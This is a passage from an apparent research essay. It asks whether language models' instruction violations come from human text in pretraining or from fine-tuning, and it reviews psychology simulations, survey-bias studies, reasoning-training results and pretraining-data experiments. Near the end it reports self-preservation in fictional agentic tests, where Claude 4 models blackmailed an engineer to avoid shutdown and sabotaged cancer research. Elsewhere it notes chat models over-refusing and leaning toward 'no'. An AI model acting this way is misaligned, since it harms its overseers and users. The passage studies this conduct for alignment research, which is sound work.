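| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Obeyed to the end | 26 (65%) | 75 (75%) | 75 (75%) |

The original experiment had only 40 people, so the 10-point difference could easily be due to chance. The timing of the refusals is more informative. Of the 25 simulated volunteers who stopped early, 23 did so after the 300-volt shock, around the point where real people began to refuse.

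The model's training text almost certainly included descriptions of Milgram's experiment, so Aher and colleagues invented another scenario. In it, volunteers believed they were testing which voices keep a sleepy driver alert, and they had to press a button that briefly submerged the driver in water after she drove dangerously. Disobedience rose sharply after the 20th submersion, when the driver pulled over and began honking, and again after the 22nd, when she fell silent. However, the new scenario kept Milgram's schedule of punishments, and there are no human results to compare it with.

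Even a perfect match would show only that the model could predict when people disobey. The model did not violate an instruction when it wrote that the fictional Ms. Wagner refused to go on, because its task was to continue the story. The copying view also requires models to use this knowledge when they respond to users.

### When a model knows the experiment

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows how much a model's behavior can depend on whether it recognizes the experiment it is in. One test was based on Solomon Asch's conformity studies, in which participants hear several people give the same wrong answer before saying which of three lines matches another. The right answer is obvious, but people give the wrong one about 37% of the time. This is a kind of noncompliance, because they were told to pick the matching line.

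Bose gave three tuned models a text version of the task. When the prompt didn't name the experiment, none of them conformed more than 1% of the time. When the prompt named it, the two Llama models still almost never conformed, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B conformed 83% of the time. In these responses, it stated the correct answer and then switched to the group's answer.

On a variant with invented symbols instead of lines, gpt-oss-120B conformed 39% of the time when the prompt named the experiment and never when it didn't. Because 39% is close to the human rate, anyone who saw only that figure would think the model had the human tendency to conform.

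Changing the details of an experiment doesn't always rule out this problem. People are more likely to choose a safe option when a choice is described in terms of gains than in terms of losses. When the prompt named this effect, gpt-oss-120B showed it more strongly in invented scenarios than in the textbook one. The model may have learned what such experiments generally find, and models given Aher and colleagues' story about a drowning driver could have relied on similar knowledge. But the models in Bose's study behaved normally on the textbook version of Asch's task unless the prompt named it. Aher and colleagues never named Milgram in their story, though their original version mentioned Yale and a study of memory and learning.

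Bose also tested for the sunk cost effect, people's tendency to continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it. The habit is common but has little justification, and no doubt many people have written about it. In gpt-oss-120B, mentioning the earlier spending changed the share of decisions to continue by less than 2 percentage points in every condition, compared with about 35 points in people. The prompts may have made the right choice too easy, because they stated that abandoning the project was more cost-effective.

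Psychologists have long asked people to divide points between arbitrary groups, such as those who prefer paintings by Klee and those who prefer Kandinsky. Participants generally do so, but gpt-oss-120B refused 14% of the time when the prompt didn't name the experiment and 24% when it did. As with Pythia, a short description of the speaker changed the refusal rate greatly. A sentence describing the model as agreeable cut the 24% to 2.5%, and one describing it as sceptical cut it to 1.9%. The model's refusals therefore can't come from people who took part in such studies, because those people rarely refused.

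### Careless and biased answers to surveys

Surveys offer a closer comparison because models can answer the same questions as people. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) compares models' shallow answers to careless responding and satisficing (settling for an answer that seems good enough). It proposes checks from survey research, such as shuffling the options to see whether a model's answer stays the same.

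In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) gave six small tuned models a morality questionnaire with two attention checks. Among 1,282 Norwegians, 92.2% passed both checks by the researchers' criterion, although an earlier screening had already removed 35 inattentive people. Three models passed at least as reliably, and the other three mostly failed. Some of the models that failed had average scores close to the human ones because they gave middling answers regardless of the question.

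These failures look like human carelessness but seem to have other causes. One Norwegian model almost always answered "1" until the researchers added "Answer:" to the end of the prompt. The original prompt apparently gave the model no cue that an answer should come next, and "1" was the first digit in its vocabulary.

Another model, Qwen3-8B, passed the checks 99% of the time on the normal scale but only 30% of the time when 1 meant the highest rating instead of the lowest. People can make the same mistake if they get used to a scale and stop reading the labels. But the model received each question in a separate conversation, so it couldn't have got used to one during the survey. It may have learned from its training text that 1 usually means low, and the people who wrote that text weren't disobeying instructions by using 1 that way.

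All six of these models had been fine-tuned, so they can't show whether base models are more like people. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared base and chat versions of Llama 2 along with three other tuned models. The researchers tested the models for five known biases in people's survey answers. For instance, people tend to agree with statements they are given, and in written surveys they prefer options near the top of the list. The researchers also scrambled some letters, which makes little difference to people's answers. They wrote 2,578 pairs of original and modified questions and had each model answer every question 50 times.

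None of the nine models had all five biases, and all of them changed their answers in response to typos (letters out of place). Llama 2 70B, the largest base model, was closest to people, but it also reacted to typos for three of the five biases. The chat models, which had been trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, were generally less biased by wording than the base models, but they were more sensitive to typos. Where typos significantly affected both a base model and its chat version, the effect was on average 81% larger in the chat version.

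So the base models were somewhat more like people than the chat models were, as the copying view predicts. The typo test may also be slightly biased against that view. Misspellings are evidence about who is writing, so a model that predicts text well could reasonably expect different answers in text full of them, whereas people taking a survey have no reason to change their opinions because of typos in the questions. Still, most of the biases that the view predicts were missing from most of the models.

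Another simulation by Aher and colleagues hints at why tuned models might stop making human errors. They had models write the guesses of 1,500 fictional people who weren't allowed to look anything up. When real people guessed the melting point of aluminium, their median answer was 240°C, and the middle half of their answers spanned 532 degrees. An untuned version of GPT-3 gave a median of 435°C, and the middle half of its answers spanned 887 degrees. With several later versions, including GPT-4, most of the fictional people answered exactly 660°C, which is correct. Aher and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning for truthfulness caused this, but OpenAI had not released enough detail to confirm it. The untuned model's answers may also have varied more because it knew less.

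## What fine-tuning removes, keeps and adds

The fourth view is that fine-tuning creates violations of its own, some of which developers want. In the 2024 experiment on base models, the chat versions refused nearly twice as many harmful requests as the base versions. Other changes are side effects, such as a chatbot that tends to answer "no" or a maths model that doesn't follow a request to avoid commas.

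If fine-tuning causes a behaviour, the base model should lack it, and fine-tuning a different base model on the same data should produce it. Researchers have tested both predictions, though for biases in judgement rather than instruction violations.

### Answering "no" to both questions

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that most of the chat models they tested leaned toward answering "no" whichever way a dilemma was phrased, so their advice could flip with the wording. For example, suppose someone on an important call learns that a roommate has a serious problem. An adviser who answers "no" to "Should I leave the call to help?" should answer "yes" to "Should I stay on the call instead of helping?", but a model that leans toward "no" may answer "no" to both.

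Researchers compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the gap between "yes" and "no" on dilemmas adapted from Reddit averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the models.

The models also had a stronger omission bias, or preference for doing nothing, than people. Some questions set self-interest against helping others, such as whether to quit a job you hate that helps a lot of people. People chose the generous option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it didn't.

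Cheung and colleagues tested whether models copied omission bias from human text, since people have it too. They compared the base model of Llama 3.1 with its chat version and with Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that only the chat version had both biases strongly. Centaur was fine-tuned too, so fine-tuning in general can't be the cause. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from tuning models to be chatbots.

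The chat model's omission bias looks like an inherited human habit, yet the base model, which is closer to the human text, didn't show it. That is a reason for caution about the copying view, although the comparison covers only one family of models and inconsistent advice isn't disobedience.

Later models have the bias too. *OMIT the Action* (2026) reports omission-bias rates from 0.060 for GPT-4o to 0.252 for GLM-4.6 in one group of five models. These rates depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. The five models averaged 0.166 on scenarios selected with a panel of simulated philosophers and 0.075 on a random selection.

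Fine-tuning can also remove human habits. A large study covered by The Decoder found that tuning models to be helpful assistants made them worse at simulating human behaviour. Its researchers recommend using base models or models like Centaur instead.

Losing a human habit can also lead a model to violate instructions. When people hear that some of the guests ate the tiramisu, they usually assume that not all of them did, although "some" doesn't strictly rule out "all". *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) measured how often models read "some" as "not all".

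| Model | Before this training | Training | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3 | 75.6% | Imitating examples of long reasoning | 39.7% |
| OLMo 3 | 75.6% | Reinforcement learning on maths | 78.2% |
| Tülu 3 | 46.2% | Learning from preferences between answers | 14.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 41.0% | Imitating another model's reasoning | 85.9% |

The direction of the change depends on the model and the training. If a model carries the literal reading of "some", which allows "all", over to instructions, it might translate every recipe when the user asked for some of them. The user would see this as a violation, which a model that had kept the habits of its training text would have avoided.

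### Training models to reason

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Developers train it to do this by having it imitate examples of such reasoning, or by using reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers. Neither method usually rewards the model for following a user's instructions about length or format.

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, added one to three checkable constraints to maths problems, such as using no commas or ending with an exact phrase. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on 50.71% of the 420 prompts. To see what the training itself did, Fu and colleagues then trained four base models on maths in several ways. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

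| Training | Prompts with every constraint met | Average maths score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.95% | 13.59% |
| Worked examples | 7.86% | 23.10% |
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 7.62% | 32.82% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48% | 28.39% |
| The same, with a small reward for marking off the reasoning | 14.52% | 24.80% |

Fine-tuning on the worked examples halved one base model's compliance while the pretraining corpus stayed the same, so the extra violations came from the fine-tuning. For the other three base models, compliance fell by only one or two points in most cases, which could be chance with 420 prompts.

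Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. When they made a small model keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it tried to stop, it met fewer constraints. They also continued reinforcement learning on that model with different limits on response length. The share of prompts on which it met every constraint rose from 17.14% to 19.05% with a limit of about 1,000 tokens and fell to 14.29% with a limit of about 8,000, while its maths improved with the longer limit.

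Repeating the constraints at the end of Qwen3-32B's reasoning raised its compliance from 43.81% to 59.29%, but lowered its share of correct answers from 70.00% to 63.81%. A reminder would help much less if the model were imitating an unwilling person. These violations look like errors of execution that fine-tuning made more common, so the third and fourth views are each partly right about them.

Other researchers found similar problems. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that reasoning before answering can make them worse at following instructions. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested instructions about the reasoning itself, such as its language or length. Every open model it tested followed them less than a quarter of the time. Training that scores only the final answer would do little to teach a model to follow such instructions.

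These results don't show how much of the damage comes from the training and how much from the reasoning itself. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, held the training constant by testing models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. With reasoning on, the pass rate on IFEval prompts fell by between 0.55 and 3.52 percentage points for five Qwen3 models. It rose for three of four Hunyuan models and was unchanged for the fourth.

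The average changes were small, but between 10% and 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail in the Qwen3 models. Reasoning raised the pass rate by 5.3 points on constraints that need planning, such as counting or coordinating parts of a response. It lowered the rate by 8.5 points on constraints that need an exact local form, where a single stray comma is a failure. When Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length, that drop shrank to about 2 points, so much of it came from reasoning models sometimes writing longer answers, which leave more room for mistakes. Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, but all four Hunyuan models showed the same split.

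The average effect of reasoning depends on how many constraints of each kind a test contains, which may help explain why reasoning greatly improved Qwen3.5 27B's results on ComplexIF but seems harmful elsewhere.

Maths training doesn't always reduce compliance either. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on maths alone. Its average success rate on IFEval rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 sampled responses fell by 9.8 points. The model had become more consistent, which helped on prompts it usually got right and hurt on prompts it only occasionally got right. A second base model changed in the same way. Each result comes from one training run.

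Wei and colleagues also found that the training changed the first token of a response the most. At the positions that changed most, the trained model's most likely token was already among the base model's top three in 89% to 99% of cases, so reinforcement learning had mostly reordered tokens that the base model already ranked highly.

The one exception was that, after reinforcement learning on instruction following, the models often opened their answers to maths problems with a token that their base models had rarely used. In one base model, the token's average probability had been only 0.4%. Whether fine-tuning kept or added such a behaviour depends partly on definition, since the base model could already produce it but rarely did.

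### Swapping the fine-tuning data

If biases come from fine-tuning data, two different base models tuned on the same data should end up with similar biases. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B each on the instruction collection normally used for it and on the one normally used for the other. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, producing 12 tuned models.

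They measured 32 cognitive biases in each model by comparing its answer to a neutral prompt with its answer to a slightly altered one. For anchoring, the neutral prompt asked what level of resources to allocate for some purpose. The altered prompt first asked whether the model intended to allocate more than 74%. A positive score, up to 1, means the model's answer moved in the direction expected of a biased person, and a negative score means it moved the other way.

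Each model's 32 scores can then serve as its coordinates, so that models with similar biases are close together. The silhouette score measures how well a proposed grouping fits. For each model it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other models in its group and b is the average distance to the models in the other group. The average is near 1 if the groups are far apart and near 0 if they overlap.

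| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Models with different pretraining were about 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining. Models with different fine-tuning data were about 4% further apart than models with the same fine-tuning data. Grouping the models by pretrained model scored 0.104, and an algorithm that looked for two groups without knowing how the models were trained got the same score.

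So pretraining mattered more than the choice of fine-tuning data, but a silhouette score of 0.104 is low. The groups overlap a good deal, and chance plays a large part. When Itzhak and colleagues averaged their three seeds, the bias scores correlated at only 0.49 and 0.59 with those of the original tuned OLMo and T5 models. The fine-tuning data also had some influence. In a more detailed comparison with separate scores for each scenario, grouping by fine-tuning data had a statistically significant silhouette score of 0.034, compared with 0.066 for grouping by pretraining.

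To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. This might have exaggerated the influence of pretraining by leaving more of the original model in place, but they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned.

Pretrained models can differ for reasons other than their training text. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, and T5 learned by filling gaps in text rather than predicting what comes next. Itzhak and colleagues list the corpus's contents, filtering and tokenization as possible causes, but they didn't separate these causes. Pretraining the same architecture on different corpora would have done so, and they considered this too expensive.

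### Biases that appear only after fine-tuning

Cheung and colleagues found biases in the chat version of Llama that the base model lacked, while Itzhak and colleagues trace biases mainly to pretraining. They can both be right if pretraining gives a model latent biases that hardly affect its answers until fine-tuning brings them out. Response tuning similarly made base models give answers that they could already match to requests.

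Suppose, with invented numbers, that base model A answers "no" to 52% of a balanced set of questions and base model B to 48%. Both look nearly unbiased. Fine-tuning could strengthen whatever tendency each model has, for example by multiplying the log odds of "no" by ten, or it could push both models toward "no", for example by adding 0.8 to the log odds.

| | Base model | Log odds multiplied by ten | 0.8 added to the log odds |
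| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A says "no" | 52% | 69% | 71% |
| Model B says "no" | 48% | 31% | 67% |

Fine-tuning might strengthen a model's existing tendencies or add a new one. These explanations would be hard to tell apart with model A alone, and the result from Cheung and colleagues fits either because they compared versions of a single model. With model B included, the two models should move in opposite directions on the same data if fine-tuning strengthens existing tendencies, and in the same direction if it adds a new one.

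OLMo and T5 moved in opposite directions on some biases, including belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, tuned | T5, base | T5, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference for certain outcomes | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias on valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |

When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the tuned models' usual data, most of the OLMo models stayed negative and most of the T5 models stayed positive, so the opposite directions probably didn't come mainly from the data.

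The base models' scores are a problem for this account, though. On belief bias, OLMo started slightly positive and became strongly negative, while T5 did the reverse. Neither starting score differed significantly from zero, so the signs may mean nothing, but nobody could have predicted the final direction from the base models. If the latent bias exists, it isn't just a weaker version of the final one.

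It is also unclear whether Llama's bias toward "no" was latent before fine-tuning. Not every kind of fine-tuning brings it out, as we can see from Centaur. The chat models came from three companies, and they may share the bias because the companies used similar training text or had similar ideas of how a polite assistant behaves. Researchers could test this by applying one chatbot-tuning procedure to several base models and checking whether all of them start to favour "no".

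The inherited share depends partly on where a fine-tuned model's tendency to refuse comes from. If human reluctance in the corpus gives the model a latent tendency to decline, D′ would reduce the refusals that appear after fine-tuning, even if the base model rarely refused. If fine-tuning itself creates the tendency, D′ would not remove it.

### Changing what a model reads before fine-tuning

Tice and colleagues pretrained models with the same architecture on different versions of a 500-billion-token corpus, which Itzhak and colleagues could not afford to do. They then midtrained the models on 50 billion tokens. Besides the ordinary, filtered and misaligned versions described earlier, they made a fourth by adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well, which made up about 1% of the text.

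They wrote the documents to match their test. For each of 2,671 questions based on articles, they generated thousands of stories, news reports and other texts in which an AI faces a similar choice, picks the aligned action and explains why it rejected the other. They generated none for another 1,503 questions based on textbooks, which let them check whether the effect spread to new situations.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
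| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The bad examples had no effect on the textbook questions, but the good examples worked on both sets. Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models identically on about 2 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the one pretrained with good examples 9%. Most of the difference between these two models remained after fine-tuning.

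Without that prompt, the model with good examples got slightly worse during fine-tuning, from 9% to about 13%. Tice and colleagues think this is because the safety examples in the fine-tuning data were mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. The good examples also didn't protect models from emergent misalignment, the broad change in behavior that can follow fine-tuning on insecure code.

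Adding the documents late had a similar effect to including them throughout training. A model trained on them only in the last 1% of training before fine-tuning chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on ten times as many throughout. If human refusals work the same way, those in a small midtraining mix could affect a model about as much as a far larger number spread across the web text.

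On the article questions, the inherited-share formula gives 14/45, the 31% reported earlier for ordinary text about AI. On the textbook questions, it gives 18/40, or 45%.

Adding good examples removed 36 of the 45 points, or 80%, but this doesn't mean that existing text caused 80% of the misaligned choices. Good examples can also prevent misaligned choices that existing text didn't cause. D′ both removes human failures and adds examples of compliance, so training on it might reduce violations more than removing the failures alone would.

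The 45% may reflect guessing rather than a tendency to misbehave. Each question had two options, and Tice and colleagues asked it with the options in both orders, so a model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time. If a model guessed on some questions and chose the aligned action on all the others, its misaligned rate would be half the share of questions on which it guessed. Rates of 45%, 31% and 9% would then mean guessing on 90%, 62% and 18% of the questions. Removing text about AI might therefore have made the model surer of the aligned answer without removing any tendency to misbehave. Even the 51% for the model with bad examples is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

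The other problem is that the researchers changed text about AI, not text about people who fail to do what they are asked. A forum thread in which someone refuses to share a recipe could be in all four corpora. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the model pretrained on the good examples scored 0.62 after tuning, the same as the one pretrained on ordinary text. The 31% shows that editing a corpus can change a model's choices, but it isn't an estimate of how much disobedience comes from text showing human noncompliance. Running the experiment at the same scale with edits to that text would take about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip for each model.

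### How far alignment training generalises

Fine-tuning may leave pretrained behaviour in place mainly in situations that its examples don't cover. When Claude 4 models were tested as autonomous agents in fictional dilemmas, they sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three possible causes. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. The behaviour might have spread from other parts of fine-tuning. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

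They think the third cause was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, while the tests required the model to take actions with software tools. If either of the first two causes were responsible, more fine-tuning should make the behaviour worse, but it became less common during reinforcement learning.

Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. This fits the mixture formula, with science fiction as the type of document. On this account, fine-tuning made the character called Claude behave well but did less for other AI characters.

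They also trained base models on stories about AI systems behaving admirably, none of them about blackmail, before general chat fine-tuning. A large set of these stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. As with the good examples in Tice and colleagues' experiment, this doesn't prove that stories had caused the blackmail. Even if some had, those stories aren't human noncompliance, so D′ would keep them.

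Kutasov and colleagues got very different results from different kinds of fine-tuning data. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three dilemmas.

| Additional fine-tuning | Misaligned behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 dilemmas like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its values | About 3% |
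| The same kind of data, about three times as much | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of conversations advising users on their own dilemmas | About 1% |

The last set had only 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million in the row above. It was also the least like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Yet the model trained on it did best on a separate, broader audit of behaviour. Direct training on dilemmas like the test improved the test score more than the audit results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

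Lindsey (2026), writing seven months later for another team at Anthropic, is more pessimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update* says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team now has tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes as one of its priorities.

If tuned models revert to pretrained behavior in situations that fine-tuning didn't cover, any violations they learned from human text should be most common in those situations and rarest on prompts like those in IFEval, which resemble what developers train on. An experiment that removed human noncompliance from a corpus and then tested the model only on IFEval could therefore find almost no effect, even if most of the learned violations occur on other kinds of prompts.
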